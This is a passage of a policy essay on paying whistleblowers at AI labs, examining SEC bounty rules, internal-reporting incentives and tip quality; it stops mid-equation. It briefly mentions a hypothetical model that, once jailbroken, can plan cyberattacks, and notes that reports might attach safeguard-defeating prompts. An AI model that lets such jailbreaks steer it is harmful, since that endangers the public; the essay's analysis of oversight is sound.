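# Would paying AI lab whistleblowers undercut internal reporting and invite weak safety claims?

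## How whistleblower bounties work and what critics fear at AI labs

A whistleblower bounty is money that an authority pays to someone whose report of wrongdoing or danger meets set conditions, usually as a share of the resulting penalty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, runs the best-known programme and pays for tips about securities fraud. Some researchers and campaigners want a similar reward for employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. No bounty for reports about safety at AI labs appears to exist yet, so evidence about its likely effects has to come from other industries and from cases where people at AI labs spoke up without a reward.

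*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical case that a researcher at such a lab might find. A routine test shows that her company's new model, after some jailbreaking (prompting that bypasses its safeguards), can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company is racing its rivals to launch. It adds protections that employees think anybody could evade, and misstates the test results in public.

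An AI lab employee with a safety concern can report it internally, to her manager, the compliance office or the board. She can report it externally, to a regulator or some other outsider. Or she can keep quiet and keep her job. A bounty of, say, $3 million for one of these options could change which one she chooses.

### Protection and payment

Whistleblower protections and bounties are different policies, and either could persuade a reluctant researcher to report misconduct. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people, generally employees, who report misconduct. If the company fires a protected researcher for her report, she can go to court to recover what she lost. A bounty pays her if her report produces results, whether or not her employer retaliates.

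A whistleblower law can include protection, a bounty, or both. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, created the SEC's programme and includes both. Much of the recent work on AI whistleblowing covers only protection. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a best-practice guide for legislators, makes recommendations in seven areas, from who should count as a whistleblower to how fast an agency should reply, but does not recommend a bounty.

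In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) complain that the AI bills before Congress help only after someone has spoken, and do nothing for a researcher who is still wondering whether the company will sue her. A bounty, whatever its other faults, bears on her decision whether to speak.

### The SEC's formula

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the conditions for an award. The person must come forward voluntarily, meaning before the SEC or certain other bodies have asked about the subject. The information must be original, meaning it comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis. It must also lead to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC then pays between 10% and 30% of the money it collects.

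If a tip meets all of this, the SEC wins a $10 million sanction, and the company pays in full, the award is between $1 million and $3 million. Since December 2020, the rules have presumed the maximum award when it would probably not exceed $5 million and nothing counts against the claimant, so the likely award is $3 million. If a colleague also qualifies, they share that amount, because the percentage applies to all the whistleblowers in a case combined.

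The award is a share of what the SEC collects, so if the company pays only $4 million of the $10 million, the range drops to between $400,000 and $1.2 million. If the company pays nothing, the whistleblower gets nothing. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions to investigators, pointed them to key witnesses and documents, and saved them a lot of time, but received no award because the SEC had collected nothing by the time of its final order. A sanction of $900,000 would also earn no award, because it falls below the program's minimum.

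Where the presumption does not apply, the SEC sets the percentage case by case, raising it for important information and continuing help and lowering it for unreasonable delay or involvement in the misconduct. After a long fight in 2011, the SEC chose not to require internal reporting. However, an employee who reports internally may get a higher percentage, and one who interferes with the company's reporting system may get a lower one.

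The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 whistleblowers in fiscal 2025. In the year to September 2026, it made 65 awards worth over $158 million, an average of about $2.4 million each, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

### Why AI safety fits the formula badly

The researcher's cyberattack finding may not meet the same conditions, because it is unclear which law, if any, her company broke. Bullock and Arnold think an enterprising prosecutor might successfully bring charges after a disaster, since some American criminal laws are very broad, but they consider it highly uncertain whether the conduct is illegal. If the company broke no law, there would be no sanction from which to pay her a 30% share.

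The dangers that worry AI staff most usually carry no legal penalty, so a bounty based on the SEC formula, which requires one, would pay nothing for reporting them. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because those focus on illegal activity and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". Newer statutes and bills protect some reports of danger even when no law has been broken, but a ban on retaliation does not create a penalty for the danger itself.

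A bounty paid as a share of penalties also depends on an agency later proving harm or lawbreaking, so it would not reward the best kind of safety report, one that stops a launch before either occurs. If a researcher tells her manager about a problem and the company delays the model until the safeguards work, there is no violation to penalize and she receives no bounty.

The SEC might be able to use one part of her story, the misstatement, which could be a securities matter if her company raised money from investors on false claims about its test results. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes AI staff as stuck with patchy state laws or with trying to make their concerns relevant to SEC legislation. Framing a safety concern this way may work against a company that lies to investors, but it works much less well against one that truthfully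 says its model is dangerous and launches it anyway.

### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

At least one current or former OpenAI employee has already gone to the SEC. In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign sweeping nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements by threatening to take away equity they had already earned. The company apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. One or more whistleblowers still filed an anonymous complaint with the SEC about its agreements and followed it with a letter to the SEC's chairman on 1 July, according to their lawyer's account in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024).

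The complaint concerned contracts. The whistleblowers did not have to prove that any model was dangerous, because an SEC rule prohibits companies from impeding people who want to tell the agency about possible securities violations, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) explained. Under that rule the mere imposition of a silencing agreement is a violation, even if it never silences anyone. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, lists four alleged breaches:

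- non-disparagement clauses with no exemption for reports to the SEC
- a requirement to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
- confidentiality terms covering agreements that themselves contained securities violations
- a waiver of the compensation that Congress intended for whistleblowers

If the allegation is right, OpenAI staff signed a waiver giving up whistleblower bounties before they had anything to report.

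The OpenAI whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC could in principle have earned a bounty. Sayidali and colleagues mention an $18 million penalty under the same rule in fiscal 2024, from which a qualifying whistleblower could have received between $1.8 million and $5.4 million. The lawyers asked the SEC to pay people who report illegal agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024). On 1 August Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask whether the company had changed its agreements and how many SEC investigations it had faced. The SEC would not say whether a submission existed, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024), and there seems to be no public record of an outcome.

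AI staff can already seek a bounty, but only for reporting a violation that the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, can punish. The SEC's rules cover privately held companies as well as listed ones, and Kohn advised AI employees to file anonymously with either agency.

### The case for paying

The argument for a bounty starts with what employees could lose by reporting. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Shares in a private company are hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale, so equity gives the company leverage over staff that salary does not. Gantt reports in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* that OpenAI initially made one departing employee's equity, worth about $1.7 million, conditional on a non-disparagement agreement.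 In the worked example, an award at the 10% floor would not have covered his equity, while one at the 30% ceiling would have exceeded it by about $1.3 million. Employees from abroad also risk losing their visas.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 well-known whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Between 57% and 67% faced retaliation, and 43–57% suffered career damage (the ranges reflect cases with missing information). Beri and Baker recommend bounties and draw on economic theory, in which the best reward rises with how much the wrongdoer gains from breaking the law and how much the whistleblower loses by reporting it. They expect both to be high in AI.

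Their sample contains only people who reported, a limitation they acknowledge. Advocates tend to assume that most witnesses stay silent, which is plausible given the consequences of reporting, but counting whistleblowers can't show how many of their colleagues saw the same thing and said nothing.

Bounties may also do little to persuade researchers who stay silent because they believe nobody will act on a report, which Ganz and Koch consider the primary deterrent. Such a researcher will heavily discount any bounty that depends on successful enforcement. If she gives herself a 5% chance of a $3 million award, it is worth $150,000 to her on average, less than one year's equity at the Anthropic median.

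### Four feared side effects

Critics expect bounties to do damage in four ways, and each ought to leave traces that somebody could look for.

The most familiar worry is that staff will bypass internal reporting because the regulator pays and their manager does not. The company would then lose its chance to fix the problem quickly. A fall in internal reports after a bounty is introduced would support this worry, as would a growing share of external reporters who never raised the matter at work. Steady internal volumes would count against it, as would evidence that most award winners had reported to their own company first. These comparisons need a baseline, because many people report externally without being paid. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the first reports went to an external party, although only four of the 30 people used a channel that could have rewarded them.

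In a worse case, the whistleblower does go to the company first, but to sell her silence. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches*, a page on a website that advocates fines for reckless AI development and bounties for reporting it, describes a hypothetical lab that offers $15 million to bury a report worth $10 million to the whistleblower.

Critics also fear that bounties would bring in weak reports. Frivolous reports, which have no reasonable basis in fact or law, differ from honest mistakes, which will be common in a field as uncertain as AI safety. The measure to watch is precision, the share of reports that turn out to be valid, but it can mislead on its own. For example, an agency might receive 100 reports a year, 20 of them valid, and then 1,000 a year, 50 of them valid, once it starts paying. Precision would drop from 20% to 5%, but the agency would learn of 30 more real problems each year.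 The fear is justified if precision falls and the number of valid reports barely changes, or if sorting through the invalid ones overwhelms the staff, but not if valid reports rise and the agency can keep up.

Extinction Bounties replies that a bounty hunter collects only after a proven conviction, which discourages baseless claims. It does discourage them, but filing is easy, and a small chance at a very large sum attracts people who have little to lose. Beri and Baker argue more convincingly that false reports weaken compliance only if they succeed, since a company that expects fines whether or not it breaks the law has less reason to obey it. Even so, somebody has to investigate a false report before it can be rejected.

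A self-interested report can still be true. The subtler worry is crowding out, in which offering money for a report weakens the moral motive to make it. At least 87% of the whistleblowers in the 30 cases seemed to have a moral motive that payment could weaken, but the experimental evidence conflicts on whether it does.

A report about a dangerous model can itself be dangerous. To convince a regulator, the researcher might attach the prompts that defeat the safeguards, or the attack plan that the model wrote. Such material is an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. A bounty could increase the risk, because the SEC treats the significance of the information as a critical factor in setting the award percentage, and a reporter on those terms has a reason to hand over more. A leak of hazardous detail that investigators traced to a paid report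 would be strong evidence for this concern, as would a pattern of paid reporters disclosing more than unpaid ones. If a programme that pays for reports had handled secret technical material for years without a leak, that would be good evidence against it.

The whistleblowers' lawyers insisted on confidentiality, but a congressional source gave the OpenAI letter to the Washington Post, which reported on it 12 days after the date on the letter. This is a small warning about leaks, although the letter contained no hazardous science and money had no obvious part in its release.

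The last fear is that bounties would make colleagues less open with each other. Safety work depends on people sharing half-formed worries, and they may stop if a colleague could earn millions from a remark or a test result. Researchers might write less down, and managers might let fewer people see the results. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit and expect its whistleblowers to face serious social consequences, which suggests that colleagues have trust to lose. Testing the claim would require measuring candour and access to safety findings before and after a bounty is introduced, both at companies it covers and at similar companies it does not. The comparison is essential because relations at labs can worsen for other reasons. In October 2026, Koch argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings had exposed the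 risks of self-policing. If staff there now speak less freely, the firings would be enough to explain it.

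## The 2011 fight over whether SEC whistleblowers must report internally first

When the SEC wrote the rules for its whistleblower programme, it had to deal with the fear that staff would bypass their companies. Section 922 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which became law on 21 July 2010, required the agency to pay whistleblowers but did not require them to report inside their organisation first to qualify for a bounty. Congress left the detailed regulations to the SEC, and many companies asked it to add such an internal-first rule.

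On 3 November 2010, the SEC proposed rules that did not require whistleblowers to report internally first. Companies, compliance officers, law firms, academics and whistleblower groups sent more than 240 letters and about 1,300 form letters in response. The SEC (2011) wrote in the release accompanying its final rules that commenters were "sharply divided" on internal reporting. The commissioners adopted the final rules on 25 May 2011 by three votes to two, along party lines, according to *SEC Adopts New Rules to Reward Whistleblowers* (2011), a briefing for companies by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The rules did not require anyone to report internally, but they gave some advantages to people who did.

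### The business case

Business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, wanted whistleblowers to report to their companies first because a company can act sooner than the SEC. A finance department that learns of a false statement to investors can correct it within days. The SEC has to open an investigation, request documents and interview people, while investors may go on losing money. Kathleen Casey, a Republican commissioner who voted against the rules, said they favoured "a pound of cure over an ounce of prevention".

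Companies had also spent years building internal reporting channels, which they now expected staff to bypass. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, had made listed companies strengthen their internal controls. A compliance office hears about many problems that the SEC can't use, such as harassment, honest misunderstandings and bad practice that has not yet become a violation. It also sorts good reports from bad ones. Morgan Lewis pointed out that a tipster needed only to allege a "possible" violation on a form, under penalty of perjury, and predicted that the SEC would have to do the sorting itself.

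The lawyers' best argument was that a whistleblower might gain by letting a fraud grow, because an award is a percentage of the sanction. Suppose an employee could report today and receive 30% of a $10 million sanction, which is $3 million. Instead she lies to the company's investigators, the fraud continues, and the eventual sanction is $40 million. The SEC can cut her share to 10% for interfering, but the statute doesn't let it go lower, so she receives $4 million, which is $1 million more than if she had reported at the start.

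This plan would be risky. While she waits, a colleague might tip the SEC or the agency might find the fraud without her, and unreasonable delay can also reduce her award percentage. In fiscal 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards for delay and none for interference with a company's reporting system. Those figures cover only people who won awards, so they can't show how many others waited too long and got nothing, but they suggest that such interference is rare among the winners.

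The SEC noted that commenters who expected employees to abandon internal reporting channels did not estimate how many would do so or what it would cost.

The argument from speed is stronger at an AI lab than at most of the companies that made it in 2011. If a researcher finds that a model can plan devastating cyberattacks, her company can postpone the launch that afternoon, while an outside agency would first have to understand the test. But the argument depends on the people in charge not already knowing about the problem. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, they know and have publicly misstated the results, so they would learn from an internal report only that one of their researchers objects.

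### Why the SEC refused

The SEC mainly worried about losing tips, because it believed that a significant number of people would report to the agency for a bounty but would never come forward if they also had to tell their employer. Whistleblower advocates made the same argument in terms of retaliation, saying that an internal-first rule forces an employee to identify herself to the people who can fire her, or at least gives them a good chance of guessing who she is.

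The disagreement therefore depended on how an internal-first rule would affect employees who would otherwise bypass their companies and tip the SEC. If the rule led 15 of 20 such employees to report internally and silenced the other five, the companies were probably right. Their case would be weaker if it silenced 15 and only five reported internally. The SEC had no data on this either. It cited academic literature, which it described as "not wholly conclusive," suggesting that a sizable share of internal reporters act for reasons other than money and would continue to report internally.

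A second reason was that if a company learns of an allegation before investigators do, someone might destroy documents or pressure witnesses. The employee may also have good reason to distrust the internal channel, for example because the misconduct involves senior managers or the compliance office.

The SEC also made the plausible prediction that a voluntary system would improve internal reporting. Employees choose to report internally when they think the company will take them seriously and not retaliate, so a company that wants to hear first has a reason to build a channel they trust. A compulsory rule would weaken that incentive, because anyone who wanted an award would have to report internally even if the company's hotline was terrible.

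Finally, the commissioners thought that requiring internal reporting first would conflict with the statute. Congress had created the programme to bring information to the SEC, and had modelled it on older federal reward schemes at the Justice Department and the tax authority, neither of which required internal reporting.

The agency considered three versions of a compulsory rule before rejecting them all:

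- The employee reports internally, gives the company time to respond, and then goes to the SEC.
- The employee reports to both at once.
- The employee goes to the SEC first and must then tell the company within a fixed period, unless SEC staff excuse her.

The last version is the most interesting for AI. It would let an agency withhold a report from a lab when a cover-up looks likely, and otherwise involve the lab quickly. The SEC rejected it because its staff would have had to judge the risk of retaliation and the quality of a company's compliance system within a few weeks, which they could not do reliably. The SEC deals with thousands of companies, but an AI regulator that oversaw a handful of labs might know each of them well enough to try.

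SEC staff already do something similar by choice. When a tip arrives, they may describe the allegation to the company, while protecting the whistleblower's identity, and give it a chance to investigate and report back. So a report that bypasses the company may still reach it, though later and on the SEC's terms.

### How the look-back period works

Besides retaliation, an employee who reports internally risks losing her place as the first whistleblower, because someone else may tip the SEC while the company investigates. The SEC addressed this with a look-back period. If the employee reports to the agency within that period, the SEC treats her report as if it had arrived on the date of her internal one. The draft rules allowed 90 days. Commenters on both sides wanted longer, some of them 180 days or more, and the SEC settled on 120.

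Suppose Ana and Ben work for an AI company that raised money by telling investors its model had passed safety tests it had failed. They find out separately.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January | 0 | Ana reports the false statements to the compliance office |
| 6 April | 90 | Ben tips the SEC, which opens an investigation |
| 1 May | 115 | Ana submits her information to the SEC |
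| 6 May | 120 | Ana's look-back period ends |

The SEC treats Ana's information as if it had arrived on 6 January, so she counts as the first whistleblower even though Ben's tip started the investigation and hers came 25 days later. This applies only if her information was specific and credible enough to make the staff open an investigation by itself. She also has to prove the date of her internal report, so she would be wise to make it in writing.

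Ben can still receive an award if his information helped. He and Ana would then divide the usual pool, which is $1 million to $3 million if the SEC collects $10 million. Ana's earlier date could increase her share. If she waits until 7 May, she may still file, but she loses the January date. Ben's report would then count as earlier than hers, and she would generally have to show that her information contributed significantly to an investigation already under way.

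The look-back rule sets a 120-day deadline for the employee but none for the company. Even so, the law firm Goodwin told clients that 120 days was far less time than companies sometimes need to understand whether a violation has occurred, particularly in complex accounting or foreign bribery cases.

At an AI lab, 120 days could be too long, because a company could finish testing a model, launch it and start work on the next one in that time. A look-back period preserves Ana's claim to money while she waits for an answer, but it doesn't make the company wait too. An AI bounty that copied the idea would probably need a much shorter window for reports about a model close to release.

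### Other rewards for reporting internally

The look-back period only stops Ana from losing her place. The SEC also added a rule that could make her better off than if she had gone straight to the agency. If she reports internally and the company investigates and gives its findings to the SEC, she receives credit for everything in those findings, provided she also sends her own information to the SEC within the same 120 days.

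For example, Ana may know about one false test result. That alone might support a sanction of $2 million and an award of at most $600,000. The company's investigators, who can read everyone's files, find that managers also misstated results for three earlier models. If their findings lead to a $10 million sanction, Ana's maximum award rises to $3 million. The rule helps most when an employee has seen only a small part of a problem, which may be common at labs where different teams build, test and launch a model.

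Ana's award may shrink if the company reports itself, because the SEC may be lenient towards companies that do. If self-reporting cuts the sanction from $10 million to $3 million, her maximum falls to $900,000. The rules let the SEC choose a higher percentage to compensate an employee in this position, but never more than 30%. If leniency reduces the total to $1 million or less, she gets nothing.

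The other inducement is vaguer. Whistleblowers can receive a higher percentage for using the internal system and a lower one for interfering with it, but the SEC declined to say how much either would change an award. It also confirmed that someone who never reported internally could receive the maximum. Morgan Lewis called the inducement an uncertain promise that was unlikely to persuade anyone.

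In 2020, the SEC further weakened this incentive to report internally by introducing a presumption of a maximum award in smaller cases. Ana's $3 million falls under that presumption, so she would probably receive the maximum of 30% whether or not she had gone to the compliance office.

Goodwin suggested that companies consider offering their own perks or other benefits to staff who raise genuine securities concerns internally. An AI lab could do the same for safety concerns without any new law, but it would have to convince staff that it did not expect silence in return.

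### Limits on compliance and audit staff

Some employees learn about misconduct because it is their job to deal with it. If a compliance officer could take Ana's report and sell it to the SEC, nobody would trust the compliance office. The SEC called this "front running" and restricted awards for four groups:

- officers, directors, trustees and partners who learn of an allegation from somebody else or through the company's own compliance process
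- employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit, and outside firms that do such work
- people at firms that the company hires to investigate possible violations
- accountants who learn of a client's violation during certain engagements that the securities laws require

A person in one of these groups can still qualify if she reasonably believes that a report is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. She can also qualify if the company is obstructing an investigation, for example by destroying documents.

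Otherwise, a compliance officer can qualify once 120 days have passed since she informed the audit committee, the chief legal officer, the chief compliance officer or her supervisor. If they already knew, the 120 days run from the day she found out. If they didn't know, she can't withhold a report for four months and then claim an award, because the period doesn't start until she tells one of them. On a plain reading of the rules, she becomes eligible just as the look-back period runs out, so she will rarely keep the earlier date of her internal report.

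The draft had excluded many more people, including ordinary supervisors, and the SEC narrowed the exclusion after whistleblower advocates objected that it would shut out those who knew most. Company lawyers thought the final rule excluded too few people. An employee who helps with an internal inquiry can take what she learns to the SEC, provided that compliance is not her main job, and so can somebody whom the company's investigators have just interviewed. Goodwin advised companies to think carefully about whom to interview. This advice is at least a small sign that bounties can make companies more guarded with their own staff, although it does not show that any company held fewer interviews.

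These limits would be awkward to copy at an AI lab. A red team, which attacks the company's own models to find weaknesses, tests a product, so it probably falls outside the exclusion. A team that checks whether each launch follows the company's published safety policy looks much more like compliance. Its members might be the first to see a serious danger, but they would have to wait 120 days or fit an exception. The exception for substantial injury covers the finances of the company and its investors. It would not obviously help somebody who feared that a model would injure the public, so an AI version would need to cover that too.

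### Digital Realty v. Somers

In 2018 the Supreme Court gave employees a reason besides bounties to go to the SEC. Digital Realty, a California real estate trust, had fired an employee named Somers after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. He sued for retaliation under Dodd-Frank, and the company argued that the law did not cover him because he had not told the SEC.

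On 21 February 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with Digital Realty. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information "to the Commission", and Somers had not done that. Covington's *In Digital Realty, the Supreme Court Hands the SEC a Big Loss* (2018) explained that the decision struck down the part of the 2011 rules that tried to extend the protection to people who reported only to their employers.

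Somers could have relied on Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects internal reports but is less generous than Dodd-Frank. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018), Dodd-Frank lets an employee sue in federal court without first going through an administrative process, gives her more time to sue, and allows her to recover double back pay with interest.

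The decision makes it risky for an employee to rely on the look-back period. If Ana reports internally on 6 January, the SEC will treat a report she files with it by 6 May as if she had filed it on 6 January. But if the company fires her on 5 February, before she has contacted the SEC, she can't use Dodd-Frank's retaliation remedy. The SEC later changed its definition of a whistleblower to match the ruling, and an employee must now give it information in writing before any retaliation takes place, according to JD Supra's *SEC Amends Whistleblower Rules*. A careful lawyer would tell Ana to write to the SEC no later than the day she goes to the compliance office, even if the SEC paid no bounties.

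Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court, 9-0, Denies Bid to Expand Whistleblower Protections* (2018) reported that some commentators expected the ruling to discourage people from resolving complaints in-house. The ruling does encourage employees to contact the SEC early, but it doesn't reward them for leaving the company out. An employee who reports to both is protected even if the company retaliates over the internal report, and a simultaneous internal report still counts in her favour when the SEC sets an award. More likely, well-advised employees will report to both at once, and the company will no longer learn of the problem before the SEC does. Employees who don't ask a lawyer may report only internally, as Somers did, and find out after they lose their jobs that Dodd-Frank's anti-retaliation protection didn't cover them.

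Business groups were partly responsible for this. The National Whistleblower Center (2017), an advocacy group, told the Court that companies had urged the SEC to count internal reports when it defined a whistleblower. Yet in the same case the Chamber of Commerce supported the narrow definition, because it feared an increase in expensive retaliation suits in federal court. That position may have saved companies money on litigation, but it gave their employees a reason not to report internally first.

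The gap could be wider at an AI lab. Sarbanes-Oxley mainly covers listed companies and their subsidiaries, so an employee of a privately held lab who reports a securities problem only to her manager may have neither federal remedy and would have to turn to state law. A study of how bounties affect internal reporting at AI companies would have to separate the effect of the money from the effect of legal protection that starts only when an employee reports outside the company.

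### What award winners had done first

For several years the SEC published a figure that seems to counter companies' fear that whistleblowers would bypass internal reporting. In fiscal 2015, about 80% of the whistleblowers had raised the matter internally or knew that the company was aware of it, according to Crowell & Moring's *2015 SEC Whistleblower Report Highlights Successes and Trends*. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 80% of award recipients in 2016 had complained internally before going to the SEC, a figure the Supreme Court used in its Digital Realty opinion. The law firm Jackson Lewis's summary of the fiscal 2021 report puts the share at over 75%, counting only recipients who were current or former insiders.

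These figures are imprecise measures of internal reporting. Two of the three include people who merely knew that the company was aware of the problem, such as an employee who overheard her manager discussing it. The 75% figure for 2021 covers only insiders, who made up about 60% of award recipients that year, so it represents about 45% of all recipients. The other recipients included outside analysts and investors, who may have had no internal channel to use. The move from 80% to 75% therefore can't show that internal reporting declined.

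Even a reliable figure would cover only people whose tips led to a successful case, and they are an unusual group. Suppose 1,000 employees tip the SEC, and only 200 of them told their company first. If 40 of those 200 win awards, along with 10 of the other 800, then 80% of the winners reported internally, compared with 20% of all tipsters. A gap like this could easily arise, because someone who has already argued with a compliance office may have better documents and a clearer idea of what went wrong, and proof that the company ignored a warning strengthens the case.

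The figures also omit internal reports that worked. If a company fixes a problem and nobody tells the SEC, no award follows. So we can't tell from the percentage how many such fixes the bounty prevented, if any.

The numbers show that a bounty worth millions of dollars has not made internal reporting irrational or rare among successful whistleblowers, many of whom tried their company first and went to the SEC afterwards. This is evidence against the most extreme fear, that the money makes the internal channel useless. But an AI lab would want to know whether a bounty reduces internal reports by 5% or 40%, and the numbers don't show that.

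The SEC left the share out of its fiscal 2022 report after including it in every earlier one, according to *Going Darker*, a *University of Illinois Law Review* article that criticises the agency's secrecy. The SEC did not give the share for fiscal 2025 either. An agency that started paying for AI safety reports could easily avoid this gap in the data by asking every tipster, including the unsuccessful ones, whether they had told their employer and what happened next.

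### The Justice Department's pilot

In August 2024 the Justice Department began a pilot programme that pays whistleblowers a share of what prosecutors recover through forfeiture in certain corporate crimes, including foreign bribery. In May 2025 it added other offences, such as customs fraud and sanctions violations. To keep companies involved, the programme, like the SEC's, credits an employee who reports internally first with the date of that report if she goes to the department within 120 days.

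The difference is that the Justice Department also makes an offer to the employer. A company that receives an internal complaint has 120 days to report itself. If it does, cooperates and repairs the damage, prosecutors will presume they should not charge it, even if the employee reached them first. A company does not get that window without an internal complaint, so companies have a strong reason to want such complaints and to act on them quickly.

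This may also start a race between Ana and her employer. Once she complains about a bribe, both have 120 days to reach prosecutors. She may file at once because she fears the company will present a milder version of events. The company, which can't tell whether she has filed, may confess before its investigators know what happened. Prosecutors would then receive two incomplete accounts, although they would have them within four months.

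For AI safety, offering leniency to companies that disclose problems promptly may be more useful than paying employees who report them. If a lab could avoid a large penalty by disclosing a dangerous test result within, say, ten days of an internal warning, it would have a reason to listen to the researcher who gave the warning. But a regulator can waive a penalty only where one applies, and launching a dangerous model often breaks no law.

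## How many of the SEC's tips are useful

The SEC's figures also help test the second fear, that a bounty will attract worthless reports. The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. The same two people had sent more than 14,000 the year before, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

| Fiscal year | All tips | From the same two people | From everyone else |
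|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | nearly 7,000 | about 11,400 |
| 2024 | about 24,980 | over 14,000 | just under 11,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 |

The pair's tips distort the trend as well as the total. The total rose by 36% in fiscal 2024, even though everyone else sent slightly fewer tips than before. In fiscal 2025 it rose by only 8%, while tips from everyone else rose by more than a third.

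It is unclear whether the bounty attracted these two people. The SEC does not name them or say whether they have ever applied for an award, and agencies that pay nothing also hear from obsessive correspondents. A critic who blames the money would need to show that such people were rarer before the programme began, but the annual reports contain no figures from that period.

### Why awards divided by tips is not precision

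The ratio of award winners to tips doesn't show what share of the tips were valid, though it makes the programme look almost useless. In fiscal 2025, 48 people won awards and 27,000 tips arrived, a ratio of 0.18%, or about one in 560. Without the two prolific senders, it is about one in 310.

Delay is one problem with comparing a year's awards to its tips. SEC staff have to assess a tip, investigate and win a case before anyone can apply for an award. The agency then posts a notice, gives people 90 days to apply, and puts each application through several rounds of legal review, so most of the 2025 winners must have sent their tips in earlier years. If tips double from 10,000 to 20,000 while awards still reflect the smaller number, the ratio of awards to tips halves even though the quality of the tips has not changed.

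The SEC also makes awards unevenly over time, so a success rate depends on the period measured. The agency denied all 24 claims it decided between October and December 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, but had made 65 awards by the end of fiscal 2026, according to Smoak. The dollar totals also vary widely. The SEC awarded over $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024, including $98 million to two of them, and about $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025.

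Many useful tips receive no award because the sanction is too small or the company never pays it. If five people report the same fraud, the fifth report may be accurate but add nothing that investigators don't already know.

The SEC also has limited capacity. It brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, according to *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm WilmerHale. That is about one action for every 78 tips the SEC received the year before. Most of those tips could not have produced a case even if all of them were true.

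The awards show that some of the tips are very useful. Of the 47 people who won awards in fiscal 2024, 27 had caused the SEC to open an investigation or examination that led to an enforcement action, and the other 20 had significantly helped an existing investigation. The published figures don't show whether the remaining tips are mostly sound or mostly worthless.

An AI safety office could do better by tracking each year's reports as a group. For example, it could publish how many reports from 2027 its staff had judged credible, investigated and confirmed by 2030. This would measure precision across all reports, including those that earned no money.

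### Frivolous tips and frivolous award claims

In fiscal 2025 the SEC denied awards to 275 people, nearly six times as many as it paid. The SEC can deny an award even when the tip was good, so these denials don't show how many tips were bad. A person may have come forward only after investigators asked her about the subject. The agency may never have passed her information to the staff on the case, or the staff may have built the case without using it.

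Some award claims are frivolous. Anybody can apply for a share of the money when a case ends with sanctions above $1 million, so someone who once sent the SEC a vague complaint about banks could apply after every banking case and hope a reviewer sees a connection. The SEC can permanently bar a person who makes three or more award claims that are frivolous or have no plausible link between the tip and the case. It barred five people in fiscal 2025 and one in fiscal 2024.

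The bar does little to deter frivolous tips, because only award claims trigger it. Someone could send 7,000 baseless tips without being barred, as long as they never applied for an award. The small number of people barred is therefore not evidence that frivolous tips are rare.

Frivolous tips and frivolous award claims also burden different staff. The SEC's Office of Market Intelligence sorts the tips, while its Office of the Whistleblower, which had 18 attorneys in 2024 besides its managers, spends much of its time on award claims. It received 396 claims that year, or 22 for each attorney. Frivolous claims mostly delay payment to honest whistleblowers, but a frivolous tip can delay the discovery of a fraud, and at an AI safety office it could delay the discovery of a dangerous model.

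### When a false report pays

Frivolous reports waste time, but a false report that succeeds does a different kind of harm: it punishes an innocent company. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, worked out when an employee would gain from making one. In their model she knows whether her company has broken the law and cares only about money. If she reports it, a court decides the case, sometimes wrongly. The model has five main quantities:

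- *R*, the reward she receives if the company loses
- *f*, the penalty she pays if the company wins
- *F*, the fine the company pays if it loses
- *p*, the chance that the court convicts an innocent company
- *n*, the chance that the court clears a guilty one

If the company is innocent, she gains on average from accusing it when *pR* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*. Rearranged, the condition is:

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *f* / *R*

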